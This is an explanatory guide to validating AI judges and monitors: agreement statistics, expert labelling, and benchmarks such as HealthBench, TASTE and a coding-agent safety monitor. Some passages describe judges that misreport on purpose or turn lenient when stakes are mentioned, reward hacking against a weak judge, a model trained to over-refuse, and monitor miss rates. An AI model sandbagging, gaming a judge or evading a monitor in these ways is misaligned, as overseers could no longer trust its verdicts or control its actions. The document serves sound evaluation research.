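# How to validate AI judges and monitors

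## What AI judges and monitors are, and what it takes to trust one

An AI evaluator is an AI model, together with its prompt and scoring instructions, that gives a verdict on another system's output or action. A judge is an evaluator that grades or compares outputs for quality, correctness or safety. A monitor is an evaluator that watches a system at work and flags suspicious actions so that software can block or a person can review them. Meta-evaluation tests an evaluator to find out how far people can rely on its verdicts.

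Michael Scriven coined the term "meta-evaluation" in a report to the Urban Institute, which had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and could not compare them. His first article on it dates from 1969, as he recalls in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited* (2009). For decades the term was used in programme evaluation, the assessment of social and educational programmes. Model-based grading spread from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tested large language models in place of human raters and gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) applies Scriven's term to checking such judges, and mentions content moderation, automated red-teaming and benchmarking as current uses for them.

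### A judge and a monitor at work

HealthBench, a benchmark from the AI company OpenAI, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The judge reads the answer and a criterion and returns "met" or "not met", and a program adds up the points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in this way to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, with 41,180 criteria to check. Keyword matching would miss answers that satisfy a criterion by paraphrase or implication, and the team's own coders had no clinical expertise.

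The monitor example comes from Claude Code, a coding agent (a model that can act, here by running commands on a computer) made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model, the monitor, that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether each risky command may run. The monitor does not see the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The monitor ought to block that command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

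### Where the verdicts go

Some verdicts are published as scores. Agnoli and colleagues report that Google's overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with GPT-4.1 judging every criterion. If GPT-4.1 judged too harshly or too leniently, the public gets a wrong impression of the product, but the product itself doesn't change.

A wrong verdict does more damage when it is used as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the judge's mistakes become part of what the model learns. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, to provide the reward. At regular intervals, three stronger judges checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit.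 They unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. When a stronger judge provided the reward, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The loss can also be invisible in the usual statistics. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Its 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that it answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on questions that were not in the training set, and it refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals. Neither its accuracy nor its overall refusal rate showed that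 it had stopped answering a whole category of questions.

Developers also rely on judges when they decide what to release. In August 2026 Anthropic made its monitor the default for individual and team subscribers, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the evidence. Some of it came from a model that re-graded flagged sessions for severity of harm. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions where people approved each action by hand, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the monitor. Anthropic also had other evidence, including an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the monitor caught 89%. If the decision had depended on the grader alone, a systematic error in its grades would have affected all of those subscribers at once.

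When a live monitor misses a harmful command, it can do far more damage than when it blocks a harmless one. If auto mode blocks a harmless command, the agent usually needs only one retry to find another route. If it lets a harmful command through, the damage may be permanent. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped a command that was part of a mass shutdown, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the processors that AI training runs on.

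### Reliability and validity

Reliability means giving the same verdict on the same or equivalent material, and validity means measuring what the evaluator's users want it to measure. An evaluator can be reliable without being valid. For example, a medical grader that returns "met" for every criterion, whatever the answer, is perfectly reliable, but it gives any two answers to the same question the same score. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, included this grader as a baseline when comparing judges with physicians. Where the physicians agreed among themselves, the grader matched their label on 85.2% of criteria, but it caught none of the criteria that an answer had failed.

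Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge whose verdict never changes to a thermometer welded to one reading. For them, a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant property alone and change it when an edit changes that property. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim overreaches its evidence. When the researchers only reordered clauses or changed the format or register, the verdict stayed the same 94.5% of the time. When they made the claim say more than the evidence allowed, such as by turning "in this basin" into "in all basins", the verdict changed only 31.9% of the time. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed it in about one case in five. The 31.9% figure is for overclaiming and may not apply to other faults. But all seven judges would have scored well on a test that used only harmless edits.

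### The four cells

The always-"met" grader scores 85.2% because most answers satisfy most criteria. Sorting a judge's verdicts by whether they are true shows what it misses. The table does this for gpt-oss-120b, the judge Ren chose in the end, with the paper's percentages converted to counts per 1,000 criteria. The judge's task is to find the unmet criteria.

| | Physicians: not met | Physicians: met |
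| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: not met | 100 (catches) | 136 (false alarms) |
| Judge: met | 48 (misses) | 716 (correct passes) |

The catch rate, called recall or sensitivity in other fields, is the share of bad cases that the evaluator flags, here 100 of 148, or 68%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 136 of 852, or 16%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 100 of 236, or 42%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, 14.8% in this table.

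Overall agreement would have been a poor guide to choosing a judge. gpt-oss-120b scored 81.6% on that measure, lower than the grader that always answers "met". Llama-4 Maverick had the highest agreement of the candidates, at 88.7%, but caught only 44.6% of the unmet criteria. GPT-5 caught 81.9% of them but wrongly failed 29.9% of the criteria the answers met.

A higher catch rate usually comes with a higher false-alarm rate. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the first stage of its monitor, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, while misses rose to 17%. The 17% is much less certain because it comes from only 52 real cases, of which the monitor missed about nine.

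How often a block is justified depends on the base rate of dangerous actions as well as on those two rates. With the same two rates, about 96% of the monitor's blocks are justified if one action in ten is dangerous, but only about 17% are if one action in a thousand is.

### Three reasons for a wrong verdict

An evaluator may be wrong because it lacks the evidence it needs or the skill to use that evidence. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows the effect of missing evidence. Ghafouri took correct runs of an AI agent working in electronic health records and made copies that each contained one clinical error, such as skipping a laboratory check before ordering a drug. The agent's final answer often stayed the same. Six judges that saw only the task and the final answer could not separate the faulty runs from the correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct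 ones. When they saw the agent's full record, they flagged the faulty runs 80 percentage points more often than the correct ones, and false alarms dropped to 8%. Giving an evaluator cases with known answers and varying what it sees can test for both problems.

Bias is a different fault, in which verdicts lean in a predictable direction for reasons unrelated to what they should measure. Judges commonly lean towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in judges used for training, finds that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting. The weakest judge that Mahmoud and colleagues measured on medical rubrics wrongly credited 37.1% of criteria and wrongly refused 1.0%. *OSReward* (2026) finds that the dominant error among judges of agents that operate a computer is accepting an incomplete task as a success. Those judges' verdicts depend far more on the agent's own account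 than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ends with a claim of success tends to pass. To expose a bias, a tester holds the substance fixed, changes the suspected influence (the closing claim, the length, the layout) and checks whether the verdict changes.

The third possibility is that the evaluator misreports on purpose, giving a wrong verdict when it could give the correct one. This is a form of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. An ordinary accuracy test cannot rule it out, since an evaluator that recognises the test can answer honestly there and misreport later. The tester has to vary the evaluator's apparent reasons to misreport, or try to draw out ability it is holding back.

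Evidence for intent is hard to get. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judges identical responses and changed only one sentence, about the consequences of the scores. With no consequences mentioned, one judge flagged 33.1% of a set of borderline-harmful responses as unsafe. When told that high scores would lead to the evaluated model being released to millions of users, it flagged 23.3%. None of its written reasoning mentioned the consequences. Either deliberate concealment or a learned habit of leniency when the stakes seem high could explain these results. Gupta and colleagues lean towards a trained avoidance of conflict, because a judge weighing the consequences ought to have been stricter when millions of users would be affected.

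### What to check an evaluator against

Each of these tests needs correct verdicts from some person or system. That source can be wrong, so it needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it. Scriven encountered this regress in programme evaluation and thought it harmless, partly because money is finite and partly because evaluator and meta-evaluator assess each other. A $100,000 programme might spend $10,000 on its evaluation, $1,000 on the meta-evaluation, and the price of a good dinner on the person who reviews that. Limited money explains why people stop checking, but it is a less convincing reason to believe the last answer.

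It is better to end the chain of checks at a standard with stronger grounds than the evaluator has. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluation of a search engine is useful only if it comes closer to what users value than the search engine itself does. Another AI model often fails that condition. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text because neither model can recognise the errors in it. Thomas and colleagues describe a more blatant case from a 2024 search competition, in which one team ranked its results with the organisers' own AI evaluator and, predictably, scored well.

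Experts are the most familiar standard. Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "gold" for assessors who know the topic and had the need that the system was meant to serve. But experts still disagree with one another. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.512. Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 versus 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). At that point, a mismatch between judge and physician no longer shows which of them is wrong. The way raters are asked to answer can also change how judges rank. In a toxicity task, Guerdan and colleagues found that one judge ranked first of eight when raters could mark every defensible answer, but seventh when they had to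 pick one.

Some tasks have answers that can be checked without relying on opinion. A sum has a correct result, a program passes or fails its tests, and Yue and Vance could compare a capital with an answer key. Other tasks have no such answers, and an automatic check covers only what its author thought to include. For example, the grader that came with the benchmark Ghafouri started from accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

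The remaining option is to take a correct case and add an error to it. If a researcher multiplies the dose in a correct prescription by ten, the right verdict is known without a panel. This depends on the original being correct, so Ghafouri kept only runs that had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter checker. It also depends on the edit doing what the researcher intended. Chen and colleagues wanted harmless edits, so they had a model add phrases they considered filler, such as "as is well known". Human annotators found that about two thirds of the edits in a first batch of 46 had changed what the sentence claimed.

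## Getting correct answers to check an evaluator against

Counting an evaluator's mistakes requires reference labels, which are the verdicts treated as correct. For most judging tasks, people have to supply these labels. The usual procedure is to choose qualified people and suitable items, have at least two people label each item independently, resolve their disagreements, and report how often they agreed before that resolution.

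### Choosing the experts and the items

The labellers need to know the setting as well as the subject. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for a study of community health workers in Rwanda, requires its labellers to be general practitioners with a valid Rwandan licence and at least two years of clinical experience in the country. A specialist from elsewhere might know more medicine but still approve a referral that no patient in the district could follow.

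AI judges can differ considerably from such a panel. In a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, local doctors in Rwanda and AI judges rated 524 pairs of a health query and a response. The AI judges agreed with the doctors on only four of eleven criteria and missed demographic bias. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* appears to describe the same ratings and how the researchers obtained them. The director of clinical services at Butaro District Hospital recruited six senior doctors with at least three years of experience, and the study paid them about US$9.17 per pair. At one rating per pair, all 524 would cost about $4,800. The doctors read 416 pairs in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Some responses were machine translations, so the analysis had to allow for the possibility that doctors marked an answer down for a translation error.

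Even well-chosen experts will see some items outside their field, and their guesses on those items add noise to the labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026), ten physicians graded five AI models' answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. They could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the relevant expertise, and they abstained more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine AI evaluators that graded the same answers abstained at most 0.51% of the time.

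If nearly all the answers in a sample are good, it will contain too few bad ones to measure how often the evaluator catches them. Philipp and colleagues took 80% of their questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, expecting more wrong answers there. A sample chosen this way no longer has the natural base rate of wrong answers.

Two labels per item can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it. More labels take more work, and the same team found a sensible compromise. All ten physicians graded a shared core of 200 questions, which shows how far the panel agrees. Two physicians graded each of the other 3,600, and the tenth broke the tie when those two disagreed. That takes 9,200 gradings plus the tie-breaks, compared with 38,000 if everyone had graded everything.

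### Labelling blind

Labellers should give their verdict before they see the evaluator's. People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring, and this distorts the measured agreement between labellers and evaluator. Suppose experts working alone would agree with a judge on 75% of items. If they see its verdicts first and accept a third of the ones they would have disputed, measured agreement rises to 83%, although the judge is no better.

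Rechecking disputed items can have a similar effect. If experts reconsider only the labels that conflict with the judge's verdict, each label they change to match the judge raises agreement, and nobody finds the items where the expert and the judge made the same mistake. The experts should also reconsider a random sample of the items on which they and the judge agreed, without being told which items were disputed.

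A reference answer can anchor people as well. The German physicians saw the answer from the original study flashcard beside the five answers they were grading. This makes grading faster and helps when, for example, a neurologist has to grade answers to a question about children's medicine. But if the flashcard is out of date, it pushes all the physicians toward the same error, and their agreement makes the error look correct.

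Labellers also influence one another. In the Rwandan protocol, twelve doctors train together on ten simulated cases, and then each member of a three-person panel reviews the real cases alone. The German physicians did not calibrate together or discuss the cases. Training usually makes sense when the rubric is new, because it clears up misunderstandings before they affect the labels. But it can also teach all the labellers the trainer's habits, so high agreement after training is weaker evidence that the labels are correct than the same agreement without training.

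### Settling disagreements

The simplest rule is a majority vote. In the German study, each label was the majority view among physicians who did not abstain. Outside the shared core, the tenth physician cast the deciding vote whenever the first two disagreed, so one person's opinions shaped all the contested labels there. Rotating the tie-breaker would have spread that influence across several physicians.

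Discussion is the main alternative. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. An AI model used transcripts of these discussions to classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix problems like these. But careful people can still disagree after a long discussion if they expect different results from an experiment, which caused 23% of the disagreements, or if they weigh importance, tractability and novelty differently, which caused 21%.

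To test whether the discussions helped, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others who had not been in the conversation. Agreement between the discussion partners would be weaker evidence, because one might only have persuaded the other. Before discussion, researchers agreed with the outsiders 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences they held with strong confidence.

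The rise from 53% to 68% combines the effect of discussion with that of counting only strongly confident preferences. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%. Among strongly confident preferences, it was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but with only about 60 comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. The data best support asking labellers how sure they are and keeping the answers they are sure of. However, the items kept are the easier ones, and a judge that does well on them may do worse on the ones left out.

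However disagreements are settled, a team should report how much its labelers agreed beforehand, separately for each question they were asked. The German physicians had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.612 on whether an answer was correct, but they barely agreed on how difficult the question was (0.208 on a related measure). The best AI evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus on correctness nearly as closely as individual physicians did. Its kappa was 0.694, compared with 0.709 for individual physicians, each measured against the consensus of the others.

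If experts do not agree with one another, their judgments may be meaningless. In a side experiment without discussion or confidence ratings, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. The AI proposals won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the team attributed the result mostly to noise.

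### Items with more than one right answer

Careful experts may also disagree because the instructions leave the question open. "Is this comment toxic?" can have two defensible answers if the rater doesn't know the context or nobody has defined "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish forced choice, where a rater must pick one answer, from response sets, where the rater marks all the answers that could reasonably apply. With response sets, the reply to a yes/no question can be yes, no, or both.

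Forced-choice ratings do not contain enough information to work out the response sets. Suppose 100 raters split evenly between calling a comment "toxic" and "not toxic". Perhaps 50 think only "toxic" is defensible and 50 think only "not toxic" is, or perhaps all 100 think both are defensible and each picked one at random. The ratings are the same in both cases, but "toxic" is a reasonable answer to half the raters in the first case and to all of them in the second. Any mixture of the two is also possible.

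The missing quantity is how many of the raters who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Call that share β. If a share p of raters picked "toxic", the share who would accept it is

p + β(1 − p).

With p at 30% and β at 0.3, this comes to 51%. A website that removes comments when at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer would keep the comment based on the forced-choice count and remove it based on the response-set count. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings determine the response sets only when the task has an option for every combination of reasonable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both answers are reasonable.

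To find out how much this matters for choosing a judge, they built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They gave each item to eight commercial models ten times in each format to estimate each judge's β. It varied widely between judges, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries, for example.

They then picked the best judge according to each of several agreement measures and checked how well it did two practical jobs, filtering content as people would and estimating how common a property is. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement did as much as 30% worse than those picked using response sets. That 30% gap was on the toxicity task, where forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, although its filtering decisions were less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, the best judge by response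 sets. But on one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa on forced-choice ratings did pick the judge that was best at estimating how common the property was.

The human response sets in this experiment were simulated. The datasets held only forced-choice ratings from people, so the team calculated response sets from those ratings using a range of values for the human β, based on its estimates for the judges. The experiment therefore shows how far forced choice can mislead if people resolve open questions as variably as models do, but not whether they do. The team also assumed a single β for all items in a task, though some comments are surely more ambiguous than others.

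The practical advice is still useful, because most of it takes little work to follow. If labelling has not begun, Guerdan and colleagues recommend writing instructions that tell raters what to do when several answers seem right, such as choosing a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie". If that is impossible, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing the judge's with the experts'. A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings for a small subset of items. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete information. A team that has only old forced-choice labels and can't collect more ratings can compare the full spread of human answers with the judge's spread, not just the most popular answer. For this comparison they favour the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human answers to the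 judge's, which penalises a judge heavily for almost never giving an answer that people often give.

Response sets also let the user of the judge decide what to do with ambiguous items. For example, a children's website may want to remove everything that is arguably toxic, while a news archive may want to keep it. With forced choice, each rater has already made that decision in their own way.

### When experts can barely judge

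Research proposals are harder to label than toxic comments or exam answers, because nobody knows yet what the research would find. TASTE tests how reliable expert labels are in this case. It started with 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and kept a pair only if one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about both after discussion. It also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores matched the labels in an estimated 77% of pairs, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

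The 95% margin of error for a share p of n independent items is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60% of 92 pairs, the margin is 10 percentage points, so the range is 50% to 70%, which barely excludes guessing, if at all. The human figure is based on 85 pairs and has a margin of 9 points. The gap between the two figures is 17 points, with a margin of 13. But many pairs share a proposal, so they are not independent. If each set is only as informative as 50 independent pairs, the margin on the gap grows to 18 points, and the human advantage is no longer certain.

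The 77% also depends on how the team constructed the pairs. In most pairs, the two proposals answered different research questions, and often no single outside researcher had scored both, so the team combined scores from different people. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs were dropped. Four proposals appeared ten times each. Without them, 52 pairs remained, on which the human figure was about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a difference well within the margin of error for that many pairs.

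Newer models have not done better. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance. In *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi reports that once a shortcut is removed, scores decline over time and fall below chance, especially for OpenAI's models. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy and that the "correct" answers are a matter of opinion.

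Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 45% could easily be chance, but a score well below 40% needs another explanation. Random errors in the labels can't produce it, because they pull every model's score towards 50%. A model that scores 30% is detecting something the researchers cared about and choosing against it, so reversing its answers would give a fairly good predictor. In the original paper, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 27% of the labels on the 52 pairs without the four frequent proposals, more than three standard errors below chance.

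Some evidence suggests the models are at fault. The researchers and the models saw the same rubric, with an instruction not to worry about how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still took this into account. On the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question, hiding that question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. The main test also asked each model to predict a particular researcher's preference, not to give its own opinion, so a difference in philosophy only partly excuses the models' errors.

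The labels have weaknesses too. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* points out that reading and discussing each proposal took about ten minutes in total, which may be too little for a considered opinion. The models also seem to weigh the criteria differently from the researchers. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly with the models' own choices. Those choices followed the models' ratings of importance, which were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences.

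So a low score on TASTE is evidence that a model does not share these researchers' taste. More labels of the same kind would not show whether the model's taste is worse. A larger and more varied panel could show whether the preferences are peculiar to a few people, but someone would have to carry out the proposals to find out which were better.

### Substitutes for expert opinion

Some research tasks have results that anyone can check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls these "number-go-up" tasks, such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks, the prompts that get it to break its rules. Researchers can compare an evaluator's verdict on such work with the measured number. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some questions are hard to measure this way, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

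Answers can be checked most strictly in mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A proof that exists in both ordinary prose and Lean can serve as a test item for a judge that grades prose proofs. If Lean accepts the formal proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem and that the prose makes the same argument. A failed attempt to formalise a proof is less informative, because a correct argument may be hard to formalise.

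*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used measurable results to score research judgement. A model was given a fixed research problem, designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The score depended on how well the resulting solution performed and how much computing it took, so it didn't rely on experts' opinions of the experiments. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less experimental computing than the best human attempts for the same performance (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Running good experiments on a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem, which explains the seemingly opposite result in TASTE. Of these two skills, only choosing the problem lacks a quick test.

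Many other tasks have neither a checkable answer nor an expert who can judge them quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes this as a central problem for training and overseeing highly capable models, and gives research advice as an example. Researchers can study the problem with a method called sandwiching. They take a task that experts can judge, hide the experts' labels, and ask non-experts to judge it with a model's help. They then score the non-experts' judgments against the hidden labels. If the procedure works, they can try it with experts on questions that the experts cannot judge alone.

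A sandwiching test needs to compare non-experts using the model with experts, with non-experts working without the model, and with the model alone. If the assisted group does no better than the model alone, the people have added nothing and may just be copying it. Success would support the procedure only for tasks like the one tested. It can't show that the model would be as helpful on harder questions, where nobody could tell whether its explanations were misleading.

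Another option is to wait for the outcome. The Rwandan protocol has two reference standards for whether a health worker or a model was right to refer a patient. For the first, doctors read only the transcript of the original consultation and decide whether the referral was appropriate. For the second, they also see what had happened to the patient after 5 or 14 days and decide whether the referral was correct. An evaluator's verdict can be reasonable on the first day and still turn out wrong, so it matters which standard a validation uses. Outcomes also depend on what people did, so a referred patient may have recovered because the hospital treated her or because she didn't need the referral.

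In research, the available outcomes are further from what a judge should measure. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison measures resemblance to what people did next, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued would score badly. *TastyBench* used the speed at which papers gathered citations, but says this is probably a flawed proxy because it rewards popularity as well as quality.

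Peer review provides labels sooner. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and labelled with reviewers' scores for soundness. But the reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, while the judge sees only the proposal. If a sound idea was carried out badly, the reviewers may have scored it low, and a judge that correctly called the proposal sound would be marked wrong.

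### Errors that experts share with the evaluator

Expert labels cannot reveal a mistake that the experts and the evaluator both make, because the comparison counts it as agreement. Suppose experts label 1,000 items and get 50 wrong. An evaluator that makes exactly the same 50 mistakes scores 100%, while one that makes no mistakes scores 95%, so anyone choosing by score would pick the worse evaluator.

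Experts and AI evaluators are likely to make the same mistakes when they have learned from the same sources. Doctors and medical models both draw on textbooks and guidelines, and if a guideline is wrong, both may follow it. Adding more doctors with the same training does not help, and can make matters worse because a larger panel that agrees looks more trustworthy. High agreement among experts makes careless labelling less of a concern, but a tester can't use it to detect mistakes that the whole profession makes.

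Finding these mistakes requires evidence that does not depend on the same opinions, such as a proof checker's output, a measured result, a fault the tester planted, or a patient's later condition. Each kind of evidence reveals only some mistakes. For example, follow-up after two weeks will reveal an infection that the panel and the model both missed, but not a cancer that takes a year to show.

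## Measuring agreement and correcting for the evaluator's errors

A tester who has reference labels can count how often the evaluator matches them. The tester can then use these counts to correct overall figures, such as the share of a model's answers that a judge rejected, for the judge's mistakes.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can be high even when a grader ignores what it is grading. The medical grader that answered "met" to everything matched physicians on 85.2% of criteria. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each passed their usual share of items but picked them at random.

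Suppose a judge passes a share j of the answers and the experts pass a share h. By chance, both would pass j × h of the answers and both would fail (1 − j) × (1 − h) of them, so the chance agreement is

E = jh + (1 − j)(1 − h).

If the actual agreement is A, the two raters agree A − E more often than chance predicts, and the most they could have gained is 1 − E. Kappa is the first quantity as a share of the second:

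κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that always answers "met", j is 1, so E and A are both 85.2% and kappa is 0.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long data-analysis sessions, using a judge model to decide whether each answer matched a reference answer. To check the judge, three annotators reviewed 450 of the answers it had judged, 150 each, without seeing its verdicts.

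| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: passed | 207 | 22 |
| Judge: failed | 9 | 212 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 419 of the 450 answers, or 93.1%. The judge passed 50.9% of the answers and the humans 48.0%, so chance agreement is 0.509 × 0.480 + 0.491 × 0.520 = 0.500. Kappa is (0.931 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.86.

### Sampling by verdict

The team chose the 450 answers so that the judge had passed about half and failed the rest. (The paper describes 225 of each, but its table adds up to 229 and 221.) This is a good way to get enough examples of both verdicts, but the sample's mix differs from that of the material the judge normally grades. The mix doesn't affect the share of the judge's passes that were right (90.4%) or the share of its fails that were wrong (4.1%). It does affect agreement, kappa, and the share of correct answers that the judge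 passed (207 of 216, or 95.8%).

Suppose the judge passes one answer in ten, close to the 10.5% that GPT-5.4 scored on the benchmark's sports tasks. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would pass 100, of which about 90 would be correct. Of the 900 it failed, about 37 (4.1%) would also be correct. The judge would therefore pass only 71% of the 127 correct answers. Agreement would rise to 95.4%, while kappa would fall to 0.77.

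The 71% is itself uncertain because it depends heavily on the nine wrong fails. Nine errors in 221 are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 8%, so the share of correct answers that the judge passes could be between 57% and 82%. The distortion is small on the benchmark as a whole, where the five models averaged about 41%. At that pass rate, the judge would pass about 94% of correct answers.

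A tester who samples by verdict should therefore weight each group by how common that verdict is in use before calculating anything else. If missed cases matter most, labeling more items with the common verdict also helps, because a small percentage of errors there can add up to many missed cases.

### Why several statistics coincide on yes/no verdicts

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal on yes/no verdicts. Papers on AI judges often report several agreement statistics side by side, but for such verdicts, reporting more than one of these five adds no evidence.

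Let a be the number of answers that both raters pass, b the number that only the judge passes, c the number that only the experts pass, and d the number that both fail. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the formula for Pearson's correlation reduces to

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

which is also the definition of phi and of the Matthews coefficient. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. But two values give only two ranks, so ranking just relabels the 0s and 1s, and relabelling leaves a correlation unchanged. Kendall's looks at pairs of answers: both raters order a × d pairs the same way and b × c pairs in opposite ways, and after a correction for ties the same formula comes out. On a scale of 1 to 5 the three correlations can differ, and each may tell the reader something.

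Kappa has the same numerator as phi, ad − bc, but it divides by the ordinary average of (a + b)(b + d) and (a + c)(c + d), while phi divides by their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The two averages are equal only if the judge and the experts pass the same share of answers. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero than phi, and the gap reflects the difference between the judge's and the experts' pass rates.

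The gap between kappa and phi is not very sensitive, though. In Ren's study of the Zanzibar assistant, gpt-oss-120b marked 23.6% of criteria as unmet and the physicians marked 14.8%, so the judge rejected about 60% more criteria than the physicians did. Yet kappa comes to 0.41 and phi to 0.43, a difference few readers would notice. It is easier to compare the two rates directly.

Agreement, kappa and phi don't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. If gpt-oss-120b's counts of misses and false alarms had been swapped, all three statistics would have stayed the same, but the judge would have been lenient instead of strict. Telling the two cases apart requires the four counts behind the statistics.

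### Abstentions

Judges and experts sometimes decline to give a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which two raters answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" on each of 100 criteria. Both raters answer "met" or "unmet" on 70 of them. The same 100 pairs of answers give three different results.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Criteria counted | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
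| Leave out | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 |
| Count as "unmet" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third verdict | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 |

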